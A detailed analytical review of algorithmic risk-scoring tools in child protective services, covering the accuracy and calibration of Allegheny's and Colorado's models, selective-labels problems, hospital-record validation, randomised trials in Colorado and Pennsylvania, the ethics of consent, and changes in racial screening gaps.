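Whether 0.76 is a good result depends partly on convention. Grimon and Mills say it indicates good discrimination, but *A Systematic Review of Sophisticated Predictive and Prescriptive Analytics in Child Welfare* (Hall and colleagues, 2023) uses a scale on which 0.70 to 0.80 is only "fair". In its FAQ, the county compares the tool favourably with digital mammography. But a biopsy can show whether a mammogram was right about a tumour, while these tests check a risk score only against whether a court later removed the child.

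On Allegheny's data, two more elaborate methods, which combine hundreds of decision trees, were no more accurate than LASSO. All three had AUCs of 0.76, so the records themselves probably limit accuracy. The county chose LASSO partly because staff could find faults in it more easily. Logistic regression without LASSO's penalty had an AUC of only 0.64, presumably because it fitted chance patterns in the data.

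The model does better than a simple rule. The developers of the first version tested a rule that flagged every referral on which somebody had been reported at least twice in the past year. It flagged 21 percent of referrals, and 15 percent of the flagged children entered foster care within two years. When the model flagged the same number of referrals, 27 percent of the children did. The developers also compared the model with a California test of a version of Structured Decision Making, the kind of manual tool that Kentucky uses. Among the 7 percent of children rated most at risk, 36 percent later entered foster care in Allegheny and 13 percent in California. But removal was already more common in Allegheny, and the follow-up there was six months longer. The top group was about 4 times as likely as the average child to enter care in Allegheny, and 2.6 times as likely in California. This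 supports Dare and Gambrill's claim that models beat manual tools, though a test of both on the same families would be much stronger evidence.

Unlike the percentage of correct predictions, the AUC at least can't be raised by always predicting the more common outcome. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, used questionnaires about parenting to predict whether children would return to their parents. Their most accurate model was right 86.4 percent of the time but identified only 16.7 percent of the cases in which children did not go home. Most children did go home, so a model could be right most of the time by nearly always predicting that they would. The sample was small, and the questionnaires are quite unlike Allegheny's records, so the result is weak evidence about the AFST itself.

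*Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* describes the opposite failure in a model that predicts abuse and neglect from insurance claims. The model caught 98.5 percent of the true cases but cleared only 9.5 percent of the other children. Its accuracy was 74.8 percent. These figures imply that about 73 percent of the children in the data were true cases, so flagging every child would have been nearly as accurate.

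### What the scores mean for a hundred children

The Colorado tool also displays the chance of removal within two years. It is under 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20. Suppose an agency flags 100 children at each score, and the displayed chances are right:

| Score | Flagged and later removed | Flagged and not removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 99 or 100 |
| 15 | 14 | 86 |
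| 20 | 48 | 52 |

Even at the highest score, 20, slightly more than half of the children would not enter foster care. If the agency flagged only those children, it would miss the 14 removals among children who scored 15. Flagging both groups would catch those 14 but also flag 86 children who scored 15 and stayed at home, about six for each removal. The model's scores can't determine whether catching the 14 justifies flagging the 86.

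A flag on a child who stays at home can still be correct. The family may have needed help, and the investigation may be the reason the child could stay. The table counts errors only against the outcome the model predicts, which is removal from the home.

The 1-to-20 scale also understates how steeply the risk rises. A score of 15 is three-quarters of 20, but the chance of removal at 15 is less than a third of the chance at 20. Grimon and Mills report that workers had the percentages on their screens but appear to have discussed only the scores.

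Allegheny's high-risk notice shows a similar balance. The county's test figures for the second version translate into these numbers for every 1,000 screened-in referrals:

| | A child enters foster care within two years | No child does |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk notice | 113 | 125 |
| No high-risk notice | 98 | 664 |

A notice is followed by a removal 47.6 percent of the time, though the same county report elsewhere gives the figure as 43 percent. Nearly half of all the referrals that lead to a removal have no notice. Of the referrals that qualified for the low-risk notice, 7.6 percent led to a removal.

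These counts assume the model is well calibrated, which a high AUC doesn't establish. If a model doubled every child's probability, the order of the children and the AUC would stay the same, but the probabilities would be badly wrong. The county published the share of children removed at each score, which rises with the score and is about 55 percent at 20. These figures are useful evidence about the years the developers studied, but they don't establish that the same percentages hold for later calls.

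If children in Colorado were spread evenly over the twenty bands, the displayed chances would imply that at least 6 percent of them enter foster care within two years. In Grimon and Mills's sample, 2 percent did so during the study. The displayed chances may be too high, but the gap could also arise because the study lasted 17 months and followed many children for much less time, or because the children were not spread evenly over the bands. Finding out would require comparing predicted and actual removals over a full two years.

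### Removal as a stand-in for harm

The developers wanted to predict abuse and neglect but had no reliable record of either. They chose not to predict confirmed findings of maltreatment because these had little consistent meaning in neglect referrals, which make up most of the county's work. They also chose not to predict deaths and near-deaths because these were too rare. Only 21 children in their records had died or nearly died from maltreatment more than 50 days after a call, and staff had screened out 10 of those calls. The developers could score 18 of the 21 children, and half of those scored 15 or more. About 30 percent of all children score that high, so the model did better than chance, but it would have given little warning about the other half.

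The first version of the AFST predicted two events recorded in the agency's own files: removal after an investigation and a new referral after a screen-out. It showed the screener the higher of the two scores. The county dropped the new-referral target in 2018 because a family in a custody dispute might draw repeated calls without any child being in danger, and because Black children were most over-represented at the referral stage. High scores on that model also made less sense to the screeners. Dropping the target changed which families looked dangerous, even though the families themselves had not changed.

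The Allegheny County Department of Human Services defends removal as the outcome for its model to predict. It considers removal "reasonably independent" of the agency because a judge decides on it and the parents, the child and the county all have lawyers. A judge is a check on weak cases but sees only the families that the agency investigates and brings to court. If investigators are quicker to seek to remove children from poor families, a model trained on the results will give poor families higher scores, and a test against later removals will count those scores as correct.

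### Outcomes that depend on who was investigated

To support its criticism of the old screening, the county points out that among the children the model rates most at risk, half of those staff investigated entered foster care within two years. But the screeners had heard what the callers said, and they may have closed the referrals that sounded less serious. If so, courts would have removed far fewer than half of the children in the closed referrals. Staff didn't investigate those referrals, so nobody knows how many of the children courts would have removed.

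Past decisions determine which outcomes the records contain, a problem statisticians call selective labels. In the county's early data, 13 percent of screened-in children entered foster care within two years, compared with 5 percent of screened-out children. The gap could mean that staff were good at spotting danger or that investigations themselves led to removals, and there is no way to tell which from these percentages alone.

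The developers wrote that measuring a child's underlying risk would require records of children whom the agency had left alone, and that such records did not exist for all referrals. They instead predicted whether a child would be removed from home if staff screened the referral in, although a screener also needs to know what will happen if nobody visits.

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) offers a method for estimating how likely a family is to be reported again if nobody visits. To see why this matters, imagine 100 families who are short of food. If nobody visits them, 30 will be reported again within six months. Visits bring help, and would cut that number to 5 if all 100 families received one. In another 100 families, 15 will be reported again whether or not anybody visits. Now suppose staff visited 80 families in the first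 group. The records will show 10 new reports for that group, 4 from the families visited and 6 from the other 20. An ordinary model trained on these records will rate the second group, with 15 reports, as riskier, even though the first group is twice as likely to be reported again if nobody visits.

In symbols, *T* is 1 if staff investigate and 0 if they don't. *Y*¹ is what happens to the child after an investigation, and *Y*⁰ is what happens without one. The records show only one of the two:

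*Y* = *T* × *Y*¹ + (1 − *T*) × *Y*⁰

An ordinary model estimates the average of *Y* from the recorded facts, *X*. Coston and colleagues instead estimate the average of *Y*⁰ by building the model only from referrals that staff screened out.

This works under three assumptions: investigating one family doesn't change another's outcome, every kind of referral has some chance of being closed, and the records include everything that affected both the screener's decision and the child's future. The third assumption is the weakest. For example, if a teacher sounded frightened and the screener reacted to it, the data would have to include the teacher's tone of voice. Coston and colleagues think this assumption may be reasonable for hotline data but acknowledge that nobody can test it.

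Testing the model needs a correction too, because screened-out families aren't typical of all families. For each referral, the method calculates:

*μ*(*X*) + [(1 − *T*) / (1 − *π*(*X*))] × (*Y* − *μ*(*X*))

Here *μ*(*X*) is the predicted outcome without an investigation, and *π*(*X*) is the estimated chance that staff would investigate. For a family that staff investigated, the second part is zero, so the formula uses only the prediction. For a family they didn't investigate, the formula adds the prediction's error, with more weight if staff seldom closed similar referrals without investigating. If they closed one in four, the error counts four times, to stand in for the three similar families whose *Y*⁰ is missing. Statisticians call the method "doubly robust" because the average is correct if either *μ* or *π* is correct. An ordinary test could make a good model look inaccurate. In the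 example, a model that correctly gave the first group a 30 percent risk would seem far too pessimistic, since the records show only 10 percent.

Coston and colleagues apply the method to new referrals within six months. It would be hard to apply to removal, because courts rarely remove a child without an investigation. The chance of removal without one therefore mostly depends on whether somebody calls again. The method handles selective labels by using much the same target that Allegheny had dropped as too loosely connected to harm.

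The problem will also get worse as agencies use the tools. The records used for Allegheny's second version end in July 2016, the month before the county introduced the first version, so no score could have influenced them. In later records, a high score may have caused the investigation that led to the removal. A model trained on those removals would partly confirm its predecessor's scores.

### The call itself

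In Colorado, the model doesn't use the allegation that prompted the call. The details of new referrals never reach the state servers that calculate the scores, and the model relies mostly on the family's past involvement with child protection. Grimon and Mills explain that a child with no history may therefore score low even if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, which staff must investigate by law. They add that a child with a long history may score high when the new complaint doesn't describe abuse or neglect.

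Allegheny's first version also left out the current allegation. The developers intended this, since the screener could judge the allegation while the model estimated long-term risk. But screeners asked for it to be included, and the county added it to the second version because this made screeners more confident in the score. The model now uses the category of the allegation but not what the caller said. It gives no weight to a current allegation of inadequate physical care, the most likely label for the teacher's call, although it does count earlier allegations of that kind. So unless the teacher's report also fell under another category, the boy's hunger and dirty clothes would have had no direct effect on his score.

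Leaving the call out of the model makes sense if workers combine the score with what they hear. But the AUC measures only the score, which is one of the two sources of information behind a decision. A worker with a score of mediocre accuracy and a detailed call might choose better than either the model or an unaided screener. Testing that requires an experiment in which some workers see the score and others don't.

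### Checking the scores against hospital records

If the AFST merely predicted what officials do, its scores would have little connection with injuries. The developers therefore linked the county's referrals to records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most children in the county use. About a quarter of the 64,371 referred children had been there at least once. For the first version, Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports these rates of hospital visits:

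| Reason for visit | Score of 1 | Score of 20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-inflicted injury (ages 7 to 17) | 0.03% | 0.65% | 21 |
| Physical assault | 0.18% | 3.14% | 17 |
| Accidental fall | 3.79% | 5.25% | 1.4 |

Hospital injuries are the best evidence from Allegheny's past records that the score reflects more than official attention, because a doctor who treats an assault doesn't rely on the agency's opinion of the family. The differences in injury rates between children with high and low scores are large for the injuries most likely to involve maltreatment and small for ordinary falls.

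However, the comparison used each child's highest score and counted injuries from before the referral as well as after it, so an assault may have prompted the call that produced the score. The comparison was also between the two ends of the scale, while staff have to make decisions about everyone in between.

For the second version, the developers compared visits after the referral for children who met the high-risk criteria and all the others. The odds of a visit for an abusive injury were 1.46 times as high in the high-risk group, and the odds of a suicide-related visit were 1.71 times as high. These relationships are much weaker, and they were weaker still for Black children, at 1.23 and 1.30.

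The developers also looked at cancer, which neglect doesn't cause. If high-risk children had more cancer visits too, the score might be identifying families who use this hospital more. For all children, the odds of a cancer visit were 1.23 times as high in the high-risk group, a difference that could be chance, and Allegheny County concludes that the tool identifies only children at risk of abuse-related injuries. But for children who weren't Black, the odds were 1.68 times as high, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.16 to 2.43. For abusive injuries in the same group, the figure was 1.60. Cancer is rare and this was one of several comparisons, so the result may be chance, but it doesn't support the county's claim that the tool identifies "only" children at risk of abuse.

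Moon and colleagues also object that the hospital figures can be skewed because agencies tend to intervene with the families they consider high-risk. The figures will understate how dangerous those homes would have been without intervention if it protects children, and overstate the danger if investigators send children to a doctor.

Grimon and Mills avoid part of this problem by using hospital records from all of Colorado, which the model's developers didn't have, and by looking at families whose scores the workers could not see. They left out visits in the first 30 days, when an investigation might itself lead to medical care. Higher scores still went with more of the hospital visits that researchers associate with maltreatment. These results make it hard to argue that the scores reflect only how agencies behave.

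Hospital records also miss some harm, since a child who is often hungry may never need an emergency room. Deaths and near-deaths are so rare that even a valid score can't identify which children will suffer them. In Allegheny, each extra point on the scale was associated with about 0.07 more deaths or near-deaths per 1,000 children, or roughly 1.4 more per 1,000 over the whole range from 1 to 20.

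### Gaps in the wider research

Reviews of the wider field find that most researchers stop at the first of these tests. In *Prediction models for maltreatment risk*, Ahmed and Shaban (2026) found 14 studies published from 2010 to 2025 that built or tested a suitable model. They assessed the studies with two standard checklists, TRIPOD for complete reporting and PROBAST for risk of bias. The models ranked people moderately to very well, but few studies examined calibration or tested a model on outside data. Many had analytical weaknesses that could bias their results, and checks on fairness were uneven.

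The earlier review by Hall and colleagues covered 15 publications up to March 2020. Two didn't report enough for the reviewers to rate the model's performance. Researchers who tried more algorithms tended to report better results. Some may have found better methods, but reporting only the best of many models also favors lucky results, which is one reason to test the chosen model again on new data. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence and Child Abuse and Neglect*, found the studies too different to combine into an overall estimate.

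Allegheny's main test used a random 30 percent of referrals, set aside by the developers from the same county and years as those used to build the model. It therefore did not use outside data, meaning records from another place or a later time. The hospital study checked the scores against a different outcome, but for the same population. Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein, in *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*, used a stricter design in New Zealand, building a model from children born in 2010 and scoring those born in 2011.

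Allegheny's experience shows why later data matter. While the first version was in use, the definitions of behavioural health diagnoses changed, so the weights no longer matched the incoming records, and analysts had to spot the problem by hand. The developers had also built the model from completed files, but during a live call some information sits in temporary tables until staff complete the entry. The county found that some variables were drawn from the finished tables, which did not yet contain that information. On those calls, the model had less information than in the tests that produced its published accuracy.

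## What the randomised trials found

Researchers have run at least three randomised trials, two in Colorado and one in Pennsylvania, to test whether workers make better decisions when they see a score. In each trial, workers saw scores only for randomly selected families. Grimon and Mills give the fullest account, of a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties.

### The Colorado trial

In this county, a team of about five social workers decides what to do about each referral. Three or four teams meet every weekday morning. After someone reads the allegation aloud, a member of the team, usually the supervisor, opens the tool. During the trial, the tool showed scores for some families and a blank for the rest, and the team then talked until everyone agreed. Teams didn't have to use the score, but when they could see it, they wrote it in their notes at least 73 percent of the time.

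The trial ran from 1 November 2020 to 29 March 2022. The software assigned whole households, identified by the children's mother, and a family kept its original assignment if it was reported again. Grimon and Mills left out about a third of the children, including those whose siblings were already in the trial and those whose referrals never reached an ordinary team. That left 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals.

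The random assignment went wrong twice. At first, the organisation implementing the trial accidentally overwrote some families' assignments, and Grimon and Mills dropped 238 children as a result. The attempted repair in March 2021 then gave siblings with no listed mother separate assignments, and if any one of them drew the tool, the whole group got it. Three such siblings had a chance of only ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight, of ending up without it. Grimon and Mills correct for this by adjusting for the number of siblings:

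*Y*ᵢ = *δ*₀ + *δ*₁*A*ᵢ + *γ*ₛ + *ε*ᵢ

Here *Y*ᵢ is the outcome for child *i*, *A*ᵢ is 1 if the team could see the score and 0 if not, *γ*ₛ is the adjustment for a sibling group of size *s*, and *ε*ᵢ is everything else that affects the outcome. The number of interest, *δ*₁, is the average difference that access to the score made across all families assigned to the tool, including those whose teams ignored it. After the correction, the two groups were similar in age, race, past referrals and past hospital visits.

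### Fewer hospital visits for injuries

Grimon and Mills measured success with records from hospitals across the state rather than the agency's own, because the score might change what the agency did and therefore what it recorded. They counted six kinds of visit, starting 30 days after the referral, and combined them into a "harm index". For each kind, they measured how far a child's count was from the control group's average, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the counts vary). They averaged the six results and rescaled the average so that the control group had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each visit of a rare kind therefore moves the index more than a visit of a common kind.

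The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score (*p* = 0.046). If the tool did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in twenty. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about 0.1. For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 higher on the index than the others.

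All six kinds of visit were less common in the group with the tool, though none of the differences was statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level:

| Kind of hospital visit | Per 1,000 children without the tool | Change with the tool | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | −12% | 0.335 |
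| Exposure to drugs or other substances | 79 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 12 | −16% | 0.585 |

The injury result amounts to about 34 fewer hospital visits per 1,000 children. Total hospital visits hardly changed, so families in the tool group don't seem to have stopped going to hospital.

The largest reduction in harm was among the worst-off children. Without the tool, 1.5 percent of children were in the top 1 percent of the whole sample for harm, compared with about 0.6 percent with it (*p* = 0.004). But this group contains only about 47 children, and Grimon and Mills did not register the comparison in advance. A few of these children had so many visits that they could move the average for everyone. When Grimon and Mills counted only whether a child had any visit of each kind, the difference in the index shrank to 0.038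 and was no longer significant. To check whether a few extreme cases produced the main result, they also reshuffled the assignments at random many times, and the result remained significant (*p* = 0.04).

Teams investigated about 30 percent of referrals both with and without the tool. Grimon and Mills found no detectable effect on new referrals or removals. Without the tool, 61 percent of the children were referred again, and the rate was 1.8 percentage points lower with it. The removal rate was 3.5 percent without the tool and 0.3 points higher with it. The trial had only about a 20 percent chance of detecting a 15 percent change in removals, so it can't establish whether the tool increases or reduces them.

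The result for new referrals is harder to explain, because a real fall in maltreatment should eventually lead to fewer reports. Grimon and Mills argue that reports are a noisy measure of maltreatment. Reports from the police, which investigators confirm relatively often, fell by 12.5 percent, while reports from schools rose by 7.6 percent. This pattern fits their argument, but either change could easily be due to chance.

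### How much the results changed

The estimated reduction in injury hospitalisations has shrunk over time. An abstract for the American Economic Association's *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024) put it at 32 percent. Grimon and Mills reported 29 percent in January 2025 and 21 percent in February 2026. Their two estimates use the same number of children, so the difference between them presumably comes from how they measured or analysed the outcomes.

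The 2024 abstract reported a second finding that did not last. Workers with the tool investigated more low-risk and fewer high-risk children, which would be surprising if the tool improved safety. Grimon and Mills later traced this pattern to 544 children whose referrals had gone to an overflow group that never opened the tool, and it disappeared when those children were excluded.

Researchers register their plans before a trial so that they can't choose whichever outcome looks best afterwards. The Colorado trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2022), a public register for experiments in economics, partly protects against this. The original plan, from August 2020, listed many primary outcomes, including new referrals, removals, injuries and school test scores. Grimon and Mills set out the detailed hospital outcomes in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before they had the hospital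 data, so they couldn't have picked the outcomes that showed a benefit. But they did not specify how to combine them. Most of the other combinations they tried gave similar results, though a simple count of distinct harm-related visits gave a weaker one (*p* = 0.100).

Together, these results make it more likely than not that the tool reduced harm in this county. They are too fragile to support a precise figure, and another research team would need to repeat the trial to settle the question. Grimon and Mills work at universities and did not build the tool, but their study is part of a research programme led by two of the tool's developers, and the registry originally listed an investigator from the developers' university in Auckland.

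### Why workers might choose better without following the score

Teams did not investigate more of the high-scoring children, which would have been the obvious explanation for a benefit. In both groups, a child with a score of 20 was about as likely to be investigated as a child with a low score. Under state law, some allegations determine whether the county investigates, regardless of the score. The county had also investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

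Grimon and Mills think the teams chose better among families with similar scores. Their main evidence comes from the children whose referrals the teams closed without an investigation. Random assignment had made the two groups equally at risk at the start, so if these children came to less harm in the group with the tool, the teams must have been better at recognising who was safe when they had it. The children's harm index was 0.06 lower in that group, though the difference falls just short of statistical significance.

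Investigators also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited in the group with the tool, compared with 6 percent in the other group. They didn't normally see the scores, so the difference probably reflects which children the teams had sent them to.

This explanation works only if the investigations also protected children. Suppose each group had 100 children, of whom teams investigated 30. If the 70 left alone in the group with the tool were 0.06 safer on average, the 30 investigated must have started out about 0.14 more at risk on average, because the two groups began with the same total risk. Yet those 30 later came to slightly less harm than the 30 investigated without the tool, so the visits must have prevented considerably more harm with the tool than without it. That is plausible if the teams found children who badly needed help, but we can't tell from the trial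 what the help was, because Grimon and Mills found no overall change in services or removals.

The teams' notes may show how they found these children. With the tool, notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (*p* = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (*p* = 0.039). Grimon and Mills interpret this to mean that the score summed up the family's past, so the team could think about what had changed and whether the present allegation was serious. In the invented case of the hungry boy, a team that already had a score for his family's history might spend its time asking whether his mother had recently lost her wages.

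The notes support this reading only weakly. The list of time words includes "history" and "past" as well as "new" and "current", so an increase could mean more attention to old records. A model used to predict from the topics in the notes whether a team had the tool reached an AUC of only about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

The tool helped mainly with difficult referrals, which fits the idea that the score saved mental effort. Where the notes contained signs of uncertainty, such as a question mark or the word "unclear", the tool reduced the harm index by almost 0.1, but it made no difference for other referrals. The pattern was similar for discussions of 15 minutes or more and for children who had recently been to hospital.

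It's also possible that the score itself didn't matter and that opening the tool reminded teams to think about the family's history. The researchers had planned to test this by giving some teams an explanation of the risk factors without a score, but the organisation implementing the trial asked them to compare only teams that had a score with teams that didn't. A partial test comes from the 11 percent of children assigned to the tool whose teams tried to look up the score and couldn't get it. These children did no better than the control group, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit as large as the main one.

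### What the algorithm might have done alone

No team in the trial decided cases by the score alone, because the law didn't allow it. Grimon and Mills estimate what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They use the control group, where they know what workers decided without the tool.

Suppose there are 100 children. Workers chose 30, and the algorithm would also have chosen 30, but they agree on only 10:

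| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would close |
|---|---|---|
| **Workers investigated** | 10 children: use the actual outcome | 20 children: assume they would have been no worse off without a visit |
| **Workers closed** | 20 children: subtract an assumed benefit from the actual harm | 50 children: use the actual outcome |

The hard cases are the 40 children on whom they disagree. For the 20 that only the algorithm would have investigated, Grimon and Mills calculate:

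max(*y*ᵢ − *R*, *H*)

In this formula, *y*ᵢ is the harm the child actually suffered, *R* is how much a visit would have reduced it, and *H* is the lowest possible value of the index, which is the value for a child with no relevant hospital visits. Nobody knows *R*, so the analysis uses a range of values.

These assumptions favour the algorithm because they treat the workers' visits to the other 20 children as useless and the algorithm's visits as helpful. Even so, workers with the tool did slightly better than the algorithm for any *R* below 1 standard deviation, and a benefit of that size would already be very large. The difference could be due to chance. The estimate therefore gives no reason to hand the decision to the algorithm, but it doesn't support the unqualified claim in Grimon and Mills's abstract that the combination "would outperform algorithmic automation" in efficiency.

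They also ask whether teams should have had to investigate the children with the highest scores, much as Allegheny's high-risk notice makes investigation the default. Among children with a score of 20 whose referrals were closed, the later harm index was almost 0.6 above average when teams worked without the tool, but only 0.1 above average when teams could see the score. Teams with the tool were apparently already finding most of the endangered children in this group, so requiring them to investigate the rest would have led to many more visits for little benefit. The difference between 0.6 and 0.1 is uncertain (*p* = 0.070).

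The estimate of which children the algorithm would have selected for investigation is more reliable, because it does not depend on any assumption about the effect of a visit. Used alone, the algorithm would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers without the tool did, but these gaps did not appear when workers could see the scores.

### Differences between groups

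Without the tool, Black, Hispanic and low-income children, and girls, had more of the hospital visits in the harm index than other children. The estimates suggest that the tool narrowed all four gaps by more than half:

| Group | Children in the trial | Estimated reduction in the gap | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 170 | 62% | 0.546 |
| Hispanic | 816 | 82% | 0.164 |
| Girls | 2,452 | 80% | 0.101 |
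| Families receiving food aid | 2,977 | 55% | 0.172 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a significant result (*p* < 0.01) for the four groups together, but Grimon and Mills found that a command in their statistical software had mishandled the calculation. They now also report a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a starting assumption about what effects are likely. They assume that all changes between a 200 percent reduction and a 200 percent increase are equally likely, and conclude that the tool probably didn't widen the gaps by ethnicity, sex or income. That is a reasonable reading, but a sceptic who expected small effects would learn less from the same data. The comparison between girls and boys wasn't in the registered plan.

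The result for investigations of Black children has attracted more attention and depends on very few people. In the control group, teams investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children. Among children with below-median scores, the gap was 43 points in the paper's regression table but 60 in its text. With the tool, this gap almost disappeared.

Each of the groups behind that comparison might contain as few as 23 Black children. The result also depends on splitting the scores at the median. In the analysis that Grimon and Mills had registered, which uses the whole scale from 1 to 20, the change is smaller and not significant. Across all Black children, the gap fell by 13 points, but the margin of error includes no change. The trial is some reassurance that the tool didn't make racial disparities worse in this county, but only weak evidence that it reduced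 them.

The county is also unusual in ways that matter for other agencies. Its population is 92 percent white and richer than average, and it investigates a smaller share of referrals than most. A group must agree on its decisions, while in Allegheny one screener makes a recommendation to a supervisor. The tool may have been useful partly because colleagues could ask why a score was so high.

### Douglas County

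An earlier trial took place in Douglas County, Colorado. County leaders introduced the tool in February 2019 as a year-long randomised trial, according to *Douglas County Decision Aid*, a page by the tool's developer, the Centre for Social Data Analytics. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman evaluated whether access to the score changed decisions to investigate, the time those decisions took, new referrals and foster care placements.

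This trial assigned the tool by day and team, so a team had the scores for all its referrals on some days and for none on others. That is a sensible way to study a single decision. It works badly for measuring what happens to children over the following months, because many families come back. If each meeting had an even chance of having the tool, a family reported three times would have a 7 in 8 chance of being scored at least once:

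1 − (½)³ = 7/8

Families that started without the tool would therefore often get it later, shrinking the difference between the groups. The COVID-19 pandemic also disrupted the trial. Grimon and Mills, who designed their own trial to avoid the problem of repeat referrals, report that Fitzpatrick and colleagues found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but had too little statistical power to detect effects on later outcomes. Transcripts of the teams' meetings have been more useful for studying how workers treat a score than the trial was for learning whether children were safer.

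Douglas County used the tool despite the uncertainty. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) lists Douglas, Larimer and Arapahoe among the Colorado counties with such a system.

### Northampton County

The newest trial, reported by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, received a risk score alongside the usual records. Access to the score led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also reduced later maltreatment referrals, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

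The Northampton supervisors acted on high scores, while the Colorado teams didn't investigate high-scoring children more often. Later referrals fell in Northampton but not detectably in Colorado. The two trials therefore don't confirm a single mechanism. The difference may come from the settings, since a supervisor deciding how closely to watch a case has different options from a team deciding whether to open one.

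The fall in later referrals is encouraging, but the placements themselves could explain part of it, because a child who has left home is no longer there for a neighbour or teacher to worry about. Hospital records would help to show whether the children were safer.

Baron told StateScoop that a high score means a child "has a very high likelihood of being removed two years later", and that the tool only nudges supervisors to pay attention. In this trial, the nudge led to more removals, so the score helped cause the outcome it predicts.

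### Families who didn't choose to take part

No family in the Colorado trial volunteered. The software assigned each household to a trial group before anyone decided whether to visit it, and Grimon and Mills note that families often never learn they were reported if the county closes the referral. The workers knew that a trial was under way.

In the January 2025 version of their paper, Grimon and Mills state that each received approval "for the analysis" from their university's ethics board. That wording covers their work with the data, but it doesn't establish that either board reviewed the random assignment of families or that anyone formally waived the need for the families' consent. The acknowledgements in the 2026 version omit this statement.

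*Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Centre for Social Data Analytics, 2019) says that the people who designed and introduced the tool referred to ethicists' recommendations for a similar project in Pennsylvania. Advice about a tool does not amount to permission to enrol families in an experiment without asking them.

US federal rules allow an ethics board to waive consent if, among other conditions, a study involves no more than minimal risk and couldn't practicably be done without the waiver. The second condition is easy to meet, because parents who were hurting their children could refuse to take part.

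The first condition is harder. The case for a waiver is that every family got at least the county's normal procedure, and nobody knew beforehand whether the score would help. But a trial tests whether a score changes decisions, and some of these decisions can break up a family. If seeing the score caused more placements in Northampton, some children there went into foster care who would have stayed at home if the random draw had gone the other way.

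A county can also introduce a tool for everyone at once, as Allegheny did, without asking any family or running a trial. That exposes more people to an untested system, so the objection about consent applies there too. The lack of consent is a reason to stop a trial early if it goes badly and to measure its harm to parents as carefully as its benefits to children. The Colorado researchers could count hospital visits across the entire state, but they had no comparable measure of how an unnecessary investigation affected a family.

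## What changed where agencies began using scores

When Allegheny County introduced its tool in August 2016, it set no families aside as a comparison group, so researchers studying the tool's effects have to compare referrals from before and after its launch. This is difficult because other things changed too. For instance, the number of children in neglect referrals rose from about 1,600 a month before the launch to about 1,900 afterwards.

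### Comparing one change with another

A method called difference-in-differences deals with part of this problem. It compares the change in one group with the change in another, so that anything affecting both groups equally cancels out. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, give the figures for a real example. The county commissioned this evaluation from the two researchers, who work at Stanford University. The table shows the share of children in neglect referrals whom staff screened in:

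| | January 2015 to July 2016 | December 2016 to May 2018 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| White children | 43.7% | 42.9% | −0.8 |
| Black children | 53.1% | 50.3% | −2.8 |
| Gap in points | 9.4 | 7.4 | −2.1 |

The rate for Black children fell by 2.8 points, but a busier hotline might have lowered everyone's rate. Subtracting the 0.8-point fall among White children leaves 2.1 points (the table's figures are rounded). Because staff scored both groups after the launch, this difference shows only whether the change differed between Black and White children, not whether the tool led to more or fewer investigations overall.

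Researchers usually do the same sum with a regression, which lets them adjust for other facts about each referral:

screened in = *a* + *b* × Black + *c* × After + *d* × Black × After

"Black" and "After" are each 1 or 0. The average for White children is *a* before the launch and *a* + *c* after it. The average for Black children is *a* + *b* before and *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* after. The gap before the launch is therefore *b*, and *d* is the change in the gap.

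Treating *d* as the tool's effect assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two rates would have moved up or down together without the tool. The 2019 evaluation gives a reason to doubt this. In the 19 months before the launch, the screen-in rate fell by 0.67 points a month for Black children and 0.22 points a month for White children, so the gap was already closing by about 0.45 points a month. The gap would have disappeared without the tool if those trends had continued for the roughly 22 months between the midpoints of the two periods in the table. A straight-line projection that long is unreliable, but it shows how much the estimated effect depends on what one thinks would have happened without the tool.

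### Fewer investigations of Black families in Allegheny

Rittenhouse and colleagues use a much longer record, 79,725 neglect referrals from 2010 to 2019, so a few unusual months matter less. They count a referral as Black if it lists at least one Black child, and as White if it lists a White child and no Black child.

The 10.9-percentage-point gap between Black and White screen-in rates shrank by 3.3 points after the launch, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.9 to 4.7. Adjusting for the allegation, the type of caller, the children's ages and the risk score reduces the original gap to 6.4 points but barely changes the estimated fall, to 3.1 points.

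The change was largest among referrals with scores of 18 to 20, where the gap of about 9 points shrank by 6. These are mostly the referrals that now trigger the high-risk notice. To sort old and new referrals the same way, the researchers scored them all with a later version of the model, including calls made before any tool existed.

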